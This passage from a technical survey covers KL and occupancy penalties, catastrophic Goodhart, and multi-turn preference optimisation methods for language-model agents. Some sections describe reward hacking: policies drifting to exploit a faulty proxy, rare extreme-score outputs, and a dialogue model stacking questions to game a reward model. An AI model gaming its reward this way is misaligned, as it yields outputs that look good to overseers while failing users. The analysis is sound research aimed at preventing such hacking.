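In other many-step problems the two can differ. Their Theorem A.5 covers any penalty that averages a divergence between action distributions over time and then applies an increasing function to the average. For every such penalty, they construct an environment in which some policy improves the penalised proxy return but has a lower true return than the reference policy.

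The environment has four states. The agent can never leave $s_1$, $s_2$ or $s_4$. In $s_3$, one action keeps the agent there and the other moves it to $s_4$. The following numbers are for a correlation of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, which makes roughly the next hundred steps matter.

| State | True reward | Proxy reward | Reference policy's time there | New policy's time there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
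| $s_1$ | 1 | 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| $s_2$ | −1 | −1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| $s_3$ | 1 | −1 | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| $s_4$ | −1 | 1 | 12.5% | 16.7% |

The only difference between the two policies is that the reference policy leaves $s_3$ with probability 1% at each step, while the new policy leaves with probability 2%. This change lowers the average true reward from 0 to −0.083 and raises the average proxy reward from 0 to 0.083. The KL divergence between the two action distributions in $s_3$ is about 0.004 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and its average over time is 0.0003 nats.

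Lengthening the horizon weakens the average KL penalty without reducing the harm. With a discount factor of 0.999 and leaving probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2%, the loss in true reward is still 0.083, but the average penalty is ten times smaller. A long enough horizon therefore makes any penalty that designers fix in advance negligible. The occupancy penalty in Theorem 5.1 would stop the change because it is about 0.145 at both horizons, which is more than the proxy gain.

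The damage comes from the horizon combined with a next state that depends on the agent's action. The agent has many opportunities to enter $s_4$ and none to leave. Unpredictable replies don't cause the damage, because all the transitions are deterministic and the only randomness is in the starting state and the agent's own choices.

### Tests on simulated tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five settings: traffic, insulin dosing, pandemic lockdown rules, a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes, and single-turn language model training. In each, they trained policies on a faulty proxy with penalties of several strengths and measured the true return.

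Occupancy divergence can't be calculated directly in very large environments. One method therefore trains a second network to distinguish the trained policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. The network's output estimates how much more often the trained policy visits each state-action pair, and the method subtracts a corresponding penalty from the reward at every step.

The table gives the median true return over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better.

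| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Single-turn language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

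The clearest case is glucose control, where the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the trained policy gives slightly less insulin at each dose. Each decision looks much like the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The action penalty prevented a catastrophe but didn't improve on the reference policy, while the occupancy penalty produced a policy that performed almost as well as one trained on the true reward.

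Whether the penalty compared visits or actions mattered much more here than which divergence it used. A KL penalty on visits scored −48.9, nearly as good as a chi-squared penalty on visits, while a chi-squared penalty on actions scored −74.8.

The other results are less one-sided. In the pandemic task, the chi-squared penalty on visits closed only about a tenth of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward. In traffic, penalising actions worked almost as well as penalising visits, and a chi-squared penalty on states alone barely beat the reference policy, at −2.18. The tomato robot did better with the occupancy penalty than with training on the true reward, so the last column is not an upper bound. Choosing the best penalty strength also required the true reward, which designers wouldn't have. However, occupancy penalties generally worked over a wider range of strengths.

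For the language model, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. Both penalties in that row apply to replies because the task is a bandit. Chi-squared scored 0.13 higher than KL, but this difference is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27).

Laidlaw and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of penalty are equivalent for today's single-turn training but "will likely diverge in the near future", once developers train agents on multi-turn conversations or with tools.

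### Adding up the penalty over turns

That prediction depends on what counts as a state. In Theorem A.5, the agent can reach $s_4$ by many different routes, and the state doesn't record which one it took. But a language model agent usually sees the whole conversation so far. If the state is the full history, the agent can reach each state by only one route.

The theorem also averages the penalty over time, whereas Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, write the standard training objective with a sum:

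$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left(\tilde r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\right)\right].$$

The probabilities of the environment's replies cancel, so the expected sum of log-ratios is the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole trajectories. Shani and colleagues proved this identity for conversations in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*.

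If the summed KL between trajectory distributions is $K$, then by Pinsker's inequality the probability of any event during the conversation can change by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. This bound applies to any outcome the designers worry about, such as the customer becoming angry or a database being corrupted.

Suppose that the reference policy takes a harmful step with probability 1% on each turn, and training raises this to 5%. The KL divergence is about 0.04 nats per turn, which looks small. Over 20 turns, however, the probability of at least one harmful step rises from 18% to 64%. The total KL divergence over those turns is 0.83 nats, but a developer who tracks only the per-turn average still sees 0.04. If the developer limited the total to 0.04 nats, the probability of at least one harmful step could rise only to about 30%.

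When each state is the full history, a KL penalty on actions is still equivalent to a KL penalty on visits. The proof by Laidlaw and colleagues for the token-level MDP assumes deterministic transitions, but that assumption is unnecessary here because the probabilities of the user's replies cancel. With a discount, the KL divergence between visit counts is exactly the discounted sum of the per-turn divergences. So unpredictable user replies alone do not make the ordinary penalty on actions fail.

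Designers still have good reasons to penalise visits to something simpler than full histories. Two very different conversations can leave the shop's database in the same state. The summed KL penalises every change of wording, even those that don't affect anything the designers care about, so a penalty strong enough to prevent harmful drift may also prevent useful learning. This would explain the glucose result, in which the best action penalty produced no improvement. A penalty on visits to database states would leave the model free to change its wording.

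In the four-state example, the summed KL is about 0.03 at both horizons, so it does not vanish as the average does. But if the agent earns a reward at every step, the total proxy gain grows in proportion to the horizon, and $\beta$ has to grow with it to keep the same balance between reward and penalty. $\beta$ does not have to grow this way if the agent instead receives a single score at the end, with a fixed maximum.

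Chi-squared divergence grows faster than KL over full histories because it multiplies across turns, while KL adds. In the harmful-step example, it is 0.16 for one turn and 19 for the 20-turn trajectory. The penalty in Theorem 5.1 can therefore grow exponentially with the number of turns, and would soon permit almost no change. Applying it to a long conversation would require a coarser description of the state.

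Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, derive a bound of this kind for agents that operate websites and phone apps. They train on single recorded steps, where an action counts as correct only if it matches the demonstration, and then test whether the agent completes whole tasks. If the KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, they show that

$$C(\pi)\le C(\pi_{\text{ref}})+\frac{H\sqrt{2\varepsilon}}{m}.$$

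Here $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a state at some step and how often that state appears in the recorded data, and $m$ is the frequency of the rarest recorded state. The term that allows for drift grows with the horizon $H$. The chain rule gives a tighter version, in which $\sqrt{H\varepsilon/2}$ replaces $H\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, but neither gives a very useful number when states are histories or screenshots, because $m$ is then tiny.

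They recommend keeping the KL term, which many recent training pipelines for verifiable rewards omit. They found that moderate KL regularisation made single-step accuracy a better predictor of success on whole tasks. This is useful evidence that small departures matter over many steps, though they studied correct actions that the reward failed to credit, rather than an agent exploiting a reward.

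### Rare conversations with enormous scores

Limiting how far probabilities move does not limit the average reward if rewards can be arbitrarily large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reference policy's proxy returns are heavy-tailed, some policy has both an arbitrarily high average proxy return and a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero. Returns are heavy-tailed when extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution.

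The construction raises the total probability of all trajectories that score above some threshold $t$ to a small constant divided by $t$. Suppose the reference policy exceeds a score of $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, for $t$ above 1, which gives an average score of 1.5. Raising the probability of scores above 1,000 to 1% adds about 15 to the average, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of scores above 1,000,000 to 0.001% also adds about 15, but with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. The agent then behaves like the reference policy almost all the time and very occasionally produces a trajectory with an extremely high score.

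If the true reward has light tails, rare behaviour with a high proxy score hardly affects it. The proxy return can therefore grow without limit while the true return ends up no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. If high proxy scores are exponentially rare, the policy can't exploit them this way, because making them more likely increases the KL divergence about as much as the reward.

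The theorem for language models assumes that transitions are deterministic and that the return depends only on the final state. Both assumptions fit a single reply, where the final state is the complete text. The proof first chooses new probabilities for whole trajectories and then finds a policy that produces them. This second step can fail when the user's replies are random, because the model can change what the user is likely to say only through its own messages. The same construction can still work in a conversation if the enormous scores come from the model's own outputs, but no policy can exploit them in this way if they come from rare user reactions that the model cannot influence.

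Kwa and colleagues state that the weakness remains when the KL penalty applies to visits instead of actions. Chi-squared divergence behaves differently because it grows with the ratio by which an event is overrepresented, while KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of that ratio. In the numerical example, moving the threshold from 1,000 to 1,000,000 lowers the KL divergence about 500-fold but raises the chi-squared divergence a thousandfold, from 100,000 to 100 million. Theorem 5.1 therefore still applies as long as the proxy reward has finite variance.

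Kwa and colleagues tested how likely this is in practice with two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the reward by roughly 0.02, a very poor trade-off for an optimiser.

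A proxy with light-tailed errors can still be unsafe. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true return can grow without limit when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, but they concede that real errors don't seem to be independent. Many agent tasks also have a reward of 0 or 1, which rules out infinite proxy returns but still allows ordinary reward hacking. Kwa and colleagues give a trading agent's profit as an example of a naturally heavy-tailed reward. Capping that reward would prevent the catastrophe, but the agent would then have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

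### What multi-turn training does to language models

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide some of the first direct measurements of how small changes in actions accumulate. They compared language models before and after multi-turn training on tasks such as coding, database queries and a grid game called FrozenLake. The trained models succeeded more often overall when given enough turns, but under tight turn limits their advantage shrank and sometimes reversed.

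To compare single decisions, they put a 4-billion-parameter model and its trained version in the same situations and sampled 16 actions from each. The trained model chose better actions than the original in only 46.8% of coding situations and 42.8% of FrozenLake situations. During training on the coding task, the reward for whole trajectories rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097.

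The improvement appeared mainly after mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues inserted a wrong action just before the decision, the trained model did better in 67.3% of coding situations and 65.7% of FrozenLake situations. Continuing from such errors, it finished 38.5% of the coding tasks, against 22.9% for the untrained model. Training had taught it to recover, which is valuable when mistakes can be undone and much less so when an agent has already issued a refund or deleted a record. (Code repair is a case where they usually can be undone, and a later section gives a performance bound for training on it one step at a time.)

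They also measured how far the trained model had moved from the untrained one. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, the trained model's actions had an average negative log-likelihood of 12.20 under the untrained model, only a little higher than the 10.25 for the untrained model's own actions. Over whole successful trajectories, however, the log-ratio between the trained and untrained models' probabilities reached about 228, compared with 26 for the untrained model's own successful trajectories.

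These figures agree with the chain rule, but the contrast between them is partly an artefact of measurement. The first comparison covers only the actions, while the log-ratio also includes the model's reasoning text, which may account for some of the shift. The 228 is also not a clean estimate of the KL divergence, because it counts only successful runs. The same selection presumably raised the 26, since the average log-ratio over all of the untrained model's runs could not be positive. Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound once the total exceeds 2 nats, so if the real divergence is near 228, the summed KL gives no useful guarantee about where the agent ends up.

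The agents got better at the task itself, so none of this was reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) examines a case of reward hacking in multi-turn dialogue. Researchers trained a model in conversations with simulated users, rewarding it with a preference reward model. Its reward kept rising, while its score on a separate benchmark, MindEval, first improved and then declined, much as in single-turn training. The model also used some of the same tricks as in single-turn training, including stacking several questions in one message. A penalty on actions can detect these habits because they are visible in single messages. The case for penalising visits is stronger when each message looks normal and the harm comes from where the conversation goes.

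No published work seems to test occupancy penalties against reward hacking in language model agents. The closest is *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024), which uses an occupancy constraint to derive a training loss from preferences between trajectories. The method is meant to stop small errors from compounding by steering the agent back towards an expert's trajectory when it strays. It does not involve a faulty proxy that the agent might exploit.

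Evidence from smaller environments is mixed. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compares three policies in several gridworlds: a safe starting policy, one that hacks the observed reward, and one trained on the true reward. In many cases, no strength of occupancy penalty ranked the policy trained on the true reward above the other two. The penalty has to be weak enough to let the agent leave the starting policy and strong enough to make the hack unattractive, and no such strength exists if the true-reward policy is about as far from the starting policy as the hack is.

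This is consistent with Theorem 5.1, which guarantees only that the true return won't fall below the reference policy's. The comparison also leaves out intermediate policies, which might improve on the starting policy without matching the best one. But the comparison does suggest that an occupancy penalty will work poorly when the desired behaviour is very different from the reference policy's.

For a language model agent, the designer would also have to choose which states to compare. A network trained on full conversations could distinguish the two policies by their phrasing, and the penalty would then suppress harmless changes of style. A network trained only on the order database would not detect an assistant that keeps accurate records but misleads customers about their rights.

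## Learning from preferences when the user's replies are random

Developers often have no numerical reward for a conversation, only raters' judgements of which of two conversations is better. The standard approach fits a reward model to those judgements, then runs reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces both steps with a single loss function. Its derivation is exact for single replies, but when the user answers unpredictably, the same derivation produces an extra term for how lucky the user's replies were, which DPO's loss omits.

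### One reply: the partition function cancels

For a single prompt $x$, the policy that maximises the expected reward minus the KL penalty has a known formula:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\tilde r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\tilde r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy takes the reference policy's replies and makes the high-reward ones more likely. The partition function $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Nobody can calculate it for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible reply. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

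$$\tilde r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Both replies in a comparison answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ is a context-only offset and cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. With $y^w$ for the preferred reply and $y^l$ for the other, training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l\mid x)}\right).$$

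This loss contains only probabilities that the two models can calculate. The developer doesn't need a separate reward model, because the log-ratio times $\beta$ serves as the reward.

### Several turns: a term for luck

Over several turns, let $V(s)$ be the best expected return from state $s$ after subtracting the KL penalties still to come. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return after action $a$, less the penalties for later turns. At each turn the best policy has the same form as before, with $Q$ in place of the reward and $V$ in place of $\beta\log Z$:

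$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t),\qquad Q(s_t,a_t)=\tilde r(s_t,a_t)+\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big].$$

Solving for the reward at each turn and adding up the turns, with $V=0$ after the last one, gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\tilde r(s_t,a_t)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+V(s_1)+\sum_{t=1}^{H-1}\Big(V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big).$$

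*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) derives this identity for a reward that arrives at the end. $V(s_1)$ depends only on the opening prompt, so it cancels between two conversations that share a prompt, just as $Z$ did, but the last sum does not cancel. Each term in that sum is the value of the state the conversation reached minus the average value of the states it could have reached after the same message. The term is positive when the customer reacts better than expected and negative when the reaction is worse.

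In the token-level MDP, only one next state can follow each token, so every term in the last sum is zero. Rafailov and colleagues use this to rederive DPO's loss with one log-ratio per token. They also suggest that DPO on full trajectories could teach web-browsing agents to explore well and could extend to multi-turn conversations. Their derivation covers the browsing agent if the same click always returns the same page, but it doesn't cover a conversation with a user whose replies vary.

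Xiong and colleagues point out that treating a whole conversation as one long reply and putting its probability into DPO's loss does not generally lead to the best policy. The customer's probabilities cancel, as they do in the KL penalty, but the customer's randomness still matters. The formula for $\pi^*$ assumes that the model can choose any distribution over complete replies, and it can't do that for conversations. Suppose the assistant's messages are the same in two conversations, but the customer stays calm in one and that conversation's reward is higher by 1. With $\beta=0.1$, the formula makes the calm conversation $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times more likely relative to the other than it was before training, which the assistant can't achieve through any choice of messages.

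### What more data can fix

Suppose the assistant has two possible openings, A and B. After either one, the customer is equally likely to be calm or angry. The calm state is worth 1 and the angry state 0, whatever the assistant writes next. Both openings have an expected reward of 0.5, so the best policy is the reference policy and all its log-ratios are zero.

Now suppose raters compare a conversation where A drew a calm customer with one where B drew an angry customer. The identity gives a reward of $0+0.5+0.5=1$ for the first and $0+0.5-0.5=0$ for the second, so the gap of 1 is entirely due to luck. Raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model prefer the calm conversation 73% of the time, since $\sigma(1)=0.73$. If DPO is trained only on this pair, judged many times, it fits a reward gap of 1 and attributes it to the assistant's words.

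A larger dataset fixes this mistake. Opening B gets a calm customer as often as A does, so with more data the errors cancel and the inferred gap between the openings shrinks to zero. Xiong and colleagues show that, with probability at least 0.9, the luck term is at most four times the square root of the sum of its per-turn variances. In the example, the luck term has a standard deviation of 0.5. If each of the 19 customer replies in a 20-turn conversation moved the value up or down by 0.5, the standard deviation would be about 2.2, and a developer would need many more comparisons to detect small differences between messages.

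Other errors remain however much data the developer collects. Raters' choices show how often one conversation is preferred to another, but the opening that leads to the preferred conversation more often can have the lower average reward. Suppose a safe opening always leads to a reward of 1, while a risky one leads to 0 with probability 0.8 and to 6 with probability 0.2. The risky opening has the higher average, 1.2, but raters prefer the safe conversation 58.6% of the time because its reward is higher in 80% of comparisons. Training with DPO on these choices therefore gives an estimate that the safe opening is better by 0.35, when it is actually worse by 0.2. If the random variation in reward has the same distribution after both openings, the estimated gap has the right sign but is too small.

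DPO can also mistrain the replies that follow an unlucky user turn. In the example with openings A and B, suppose the assistant has two equally good apologies for an angry customer, and the reference policy uses each half the time. Conversations with angry customers usually lose the comparison, so making the assistant's replies in them less likely lowers the DPO loss. The policy can't make both apologies less likely, because their probabilities sum to 1. But if it uses one apology 99% of the time, that apology's log-ratio rises by only 0.7 while the other's falls by 3.9. For randomly paired conversations and $\beta=0.1$, this change lowers the expected loss from 0.693 to 0.683. Training therefore pushes the policy to abandon one of two equally good replies. This doesn't happen with single replies, because both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, so a difficult prompt can't put one of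 them at a disadvantage.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that the multi-turn version of DPO's loss "is biased and cannot lead to the optimal policy" when replies are random. They propose estimating $V$ with a second network, using it to calculate the luck in each conversation, and including that amount in the comparison. They leave this for future work and note that the change would make DPO much more like ordinary reinforcement learning.

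### Tool use with predictable replies

Xiong and colleagues instead chose a task with predictable replies, in which the model solves mathematics problems by writing Python code, reading the interpreter's output and continuing for up to six rounds. The same code normally gives the same output, so the luck term is zero and the sum of the model's log-ratios is the right quantity to compare. Their method, M-DPO, doesn't assume that the model writes the whole trajectory, but it still requires predictable replies.

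In practice, the main change is that the loss excludes the interpreter's output. Their single-turn DPO baseline treats the trajectory as one long reply, which also trains the model to predict what the interpreter will print. They started from models already trained on worked examples, sampled 30 solutions per problem in each of three rounds, and paired solutions that reached the right final answer with solutions that didn't. The accuracy of Gemma-1.1, a 7-billion-parameter model, was as follows.

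| Method | GSM8K (school problems) | MATH (harder problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| Further training on correct solutions only | 79.2% | 47.3% |
| Single-turn DPO | 81.7% | 48.9% |
| M-DPO, fixed reference policy | 79.9% | 48.0% |
| M-DPO, updated reference policy | 83.9% | 51.2% |

Xiong and colleagues found that M-DPO with an updated reference policy beat single-turn DPO by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points for all four models they tried. They attribute the difference to the interpreter's messages, which can be long and strange when the code is bad.

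The choice of reference policy mattered more than the treatment of those messages. The best version replaced the reference policy with the newly trained model after every round. Keeping the original reference policy lowered scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.2 on MATH. When the reference is updated, the KL penalty limits how far the model moves in each round, but over many rounds the model can still move far from where it started. Developers who update the reference therefore give up much of the protection that the penalty offers against a faulty proxy.

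The proxy, a check of the final answer, was faulty because the models sometimes gave a memorised answer even though their reasoning was wrong. Xiong and colleagues removed solutions in which the model ignored an error from the last code run but still gave the right answer. This filter catches only mistakes that cause an interpreter error.

They also prove a learning guarantee for environments with random and unknown replies. But the guarantee applies to a theoretical algorithm that fits a model of those replies and uses it to plan, and they did not use that algorithm in the experiments.

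Later work has kept the assumption of predictable replies even when it replaced DPO's loss. Yuan and colleagues fit the same identity by least squares, using rewards instead of preferences and the model's own outputs as value estimates. Their method outperformed GRPO by an average of 1.3 points on mathematics benchmarks. They assume deterministic transitions, which is correct when a model writes out one solution. In a conversation where the user's replies are random, their method would also attribute the effects of that randomness to the model's words.

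### Comparing visits instead of actions

DMPO, the method in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, starts from a penalty on the occupancy measure. If $d$ is the occupancy measure rescaled to sum to 1, the best distribution of visits under this penalty is

$$d^*(s,a)=\frac1Z\,d_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\,e^{\tilde r(s,a)/\beta}.$$

$Z$ is now the same constant for every state, so there is no longer a separate unknown for each one. But each turn adds one $\log Z$, so the terms still don't cancel when one conversation has five turns and the other has eight. DMPO solves this by dividing each conversation's total by its discounted length. Earlier methods of this kind required both conversations to have the same length.

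The probabilities of the environment's replies then cancel in the ratio of the two occupancy measures. What remains is DPO's loss with a weight on each turn's log-ratio. Counting turns from $t=0$ in a trajectory of length $T$, the weight is

$$\phi(t,T)=\frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

The first turn always has a weight of 1. With $\gamma=0.9$ and ten turns, the last turn has a weight of about 0.06.

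These steps do not remove the effect of luck. The formula for $d^*$ assumes the agent can freely choose how often it visits each state, but in the example with two openings, the agent can't make calm customers more common than angry ones. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* acknowledges the problem, says that in general no loss function can optimise the objective exactly in these environments, and describes DMPO as "a good approximation". The low weight on late turns may still help, because it reduces the influence of what the agent wrote after a lucky or unlucky reply.

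The experiments used a simulated shop, text-based school science experiments, and household tasks, all with an expert's trajectory as the preferred one. When many of the rejected trajectories were repetitive or meaningless, DMPO scored higher than DPO in eight of ten comparisons, but usually by 0.025 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. In one of the two exceptions, DPO scored 0.041 higher. When the rejected trajectories were better, DMPO scored 0.701 in the shop, compared with 0.698 for a method that repeatedly collects new data and applies DPO. Its lead over that method was larger on familiar science tasks (0.724 against 0.685).

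DPO's performance also fell quickly as the losing trajectories got longer, while DMPO's did not. This is decent evidence that dividing by length is useful. These results don't show that DMPO can handle an unpredictable user, because the setup defines the next state as a function of the current state and action.

*SDPO* (2025), which applies preference training to social dialogue, argues that DMPO counts the discount factor twice. SDPO finds the turn where a conversation went wrong and compares segments of equal length from the good and bad versions, so it doesn't need to divide by length. This shows more precisely which messages mattered, but a customer's lucky reply inside a segment can still make the messages around it look better than they are.

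### Judging whole conversations

Lang and colleagues address the separate question of what raters should compare. Suppose a customer writes only that an order arrived broken. The assistant can guess which order and start a refund, or ask for the order number. Guessing solves the problem 60% of the time. If the assistant asks, 80% of customers answer, and it then gives the correct refund 95% of the time, so asking solves the problem 76% of the time. But a rater who sees only one turn compares an attempt to help with a question that hasn't solved anything yet.

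If the current model often misreads order numbers, asking may be worse than guessing, but that judgement is out of date once training fixes the weakness. Lang and colleagues also describe a seller whose very high opening price looks like a mistake in isolation but can be part of a good bargaining strategy.

The MTPO algorithm therefore learns from preferences between whole conversations. It runs two conversations from the same prompt with the current policy, and a preference model estimates the probability that one is better than the other. A second network predicts how well the policy will do from each turn. Training makes a message more likely if the result was better than that prediction, subject to the usual KL penalty.

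MTPO does not require predictable replies or the Bradley-Terry model. It does not assume that preferences come from any reward, so raters may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It searches for a policy that no other policy beats on average, after allowing for the KL penalties. In the earlier example, MTPO would favour the safe opening because it wins more comparisons, while a method that maximises average reward would choose the risky one. The right opening depends on whether the shop wants its assistant to win most comparisons or earn the highest average reward.

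Lang and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from this unbeatable policy to the current one is at most

$$\frac{32\,H\,\mathcal Q^2}{\alpha^2(t+1)}$$

after $t$ updates, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the KL penalty and $\mathcal Q$ is a bound on the Q-function. The theorem allows random replies but assumes exact Q-values for every state. Their general bound on $\mathcal Q$ can grow in proportion to the horizon, in which case the whole bound grows with its cube.

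The paper introduces Education Dialogue to test MTPO. In this environment, a teacher model explains a topic to a student model that has its own preferred way of learning. The paper compares MTPO with two forms of turn-by-turn training. In one, a judge rated two possible replies by their likely effect on the whole conversation. In the other, the conversation was continued to the end from each reply, and the judge compared the results. The paper also tests multi-turn reinforcement learning with a reward model fitted to preferences between whole conversations.

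The teacher trained with the better version of MTPO beat both kinds of turn-by-turn teacher, winning 64.6% and 63.4% of comparisons against the versions that used reward models. Multi-turn training with a reward model won 60.1% and 59.2%. These figures come from a teacher with 770 million parameters and a small judge model. With a 3-billion-parameter teacher and a stronger judge, MTPO won 95.1% of comparisons against turn-by-turn training, and multi-turn training with a reward model won 82.0%. A language model supplied all the preferences, so the results don't show that human students would learn more.

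Following both replies to the end of the conversation didn't help turn-by-turn training much. When the two turn-by-turn teachers with reward models were compared directly, the one whose judge had seen only the current replies won 51.5% of the time. Lang and colleagues suggest that judgements based on old continuations become wrong as the policy changes.

They also ran a car-selling task with an explicit reward based on the sale price. When the algorithms could query the real reward or preference during training, ordinary reinforcement learning scored 58.4 and MTPO 57.1. When they learned from a fixed set of preferences, MTPO scored 58.6 and the reward model approach 53.2. MTPO therefore lost little by using only comparisons.

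### Averaging over possible futures

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, handle random replies with a method called REFUEL. It starts a conversation between the current model and a simulated user, stops at a randomly chosen turn, and samples two different messages from the model. It then continues both versions to the end and scores each complete conversation. With $s$ for the shared history, $y$ and $y'$ for the two messages, and $R$ and $R'$ for the final scores, training minimises

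$$\left(\frac1\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid s)}{\pi_t(y\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid s)}{\pi_t(y'\mid s)}\right]-(R-R')\right)^2.$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the current policy, and $1/\eta$ has the role of $\beta$. The value of the shared history cancels, and the loss contains log-ratios only for the two messages where the conversations first differ. Later replies affect the scores, but the loss does not attribute those scores to the model's later messages.

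The squared error removes the bias from luck. The best least-squares prediction of a random quantity is its average, and the average of $R-R'$ is the difference between the Q-values of the two messages. With openings A and B, the difference in scores is 1 a quarter of the time, −1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so the average is correctly 0. For the safe and risky openings, the average is correctly −0.2. Luck still adds noise to each sample, and REFUEL needs enough samples to average it out.

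REFUEL drops the assumption that replies are predictable, but it needs a numerical score for every finished conversation, which preferences alone do not supply. It also has to restart conversations from the same point, which Gao and colleagues note is trivial with text because the model can read the same history twice. Restarting is harder with a real customer, who can't react to two different messages as if each were the only one, or with a tool that has already issued a refund.

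Their main motivation was a different problem, covariate shift, which is a mismatch between the situations a model trains on and those it later encounters. A common way to train on stored multi-turn conversations is to treat everything before the last reply as the prompt and train only on that reply. But another model wrote the earlier turns. Once deployed, the trained model has to continue from its own earlier messages, which may lead to situations that the stored conversations rarely contain. This problem arises because the next state depends on the model's actions, and it would exist even if every user were perfectly predictable.

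The REFUEL paper tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the user. GPT-4 compared the trained model's conversations with those of the model before this training. The following win rates are for REFUEL and REBEL, an earlier method that applies the same regression to single replies, with different training data.

| Training data | Win rate at turn 1 | Win rate at turn 5 | Average over five turns |
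|---|---|---|---|
| Stored history and replies, last turn only | 51.6% | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| Stored history, new replies, last turn only | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Stored history, new continuations, any turn | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| Model's own history, last turn only | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Model's own history, any turn (REFUEL) | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

A model trained only on the last turn of stored conversations did worse than the untrained model by turn 5. Letting the model write its own replies and history raised the average win rate by 7.5 points, and training on every turn added another 2.4. Each single-turn win rate comes from 500 test prompts and has a standard error of about 2 points, so the smaller differences are uncertain. REFUEL had higher win rates than the 70-billion-parameter model at turns 4 and 5, but the larger model had a higher average because it did much better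 in the early turns.

In a second test, Gao and colleagues took the user's questions from existing datasets and kept them the same whatever the model said. REFUEL still had the highest win rates, at 82.8% on one dataset and 79.6% on another. The best alternatives reached 80.2% and 73.4%. Because the user could not react to the model, the gain cannot come from handling lucky or unlucky reactions better. This suggests that much of REFUEL's advantage comes from reducing covariate shift. Neither experiment isolates the benefit of removing luck in the user's reactions.

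The theoretical guarantee is also weaker for long conversations. Gao and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds, at least one of the trained policies falls short of a comparison policy $\pi^\dagger$ by no more than a constant times

$$H\sqrt{\frac1T}+H\sqrt{C_s\,C_y\,\varepsilon}.$$

The regression's average squared error is $\varepsilon$. $C_s$ is the largest ratio of how often $\pi^\dagger$ visits a state to how often the policies in training do, and $C_y$ is the same ratio for choosing a reply. Because the state is the full history, $C_s can be enormous. If $\pi^\dagger$ is twice as likely as those policies to write each message in some conversation, the ratio at turn 20 is $2^{19}$, or about 500,000. The guarantee is then weak unless the regression is extremely accurate.

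### The reward that the policy implies

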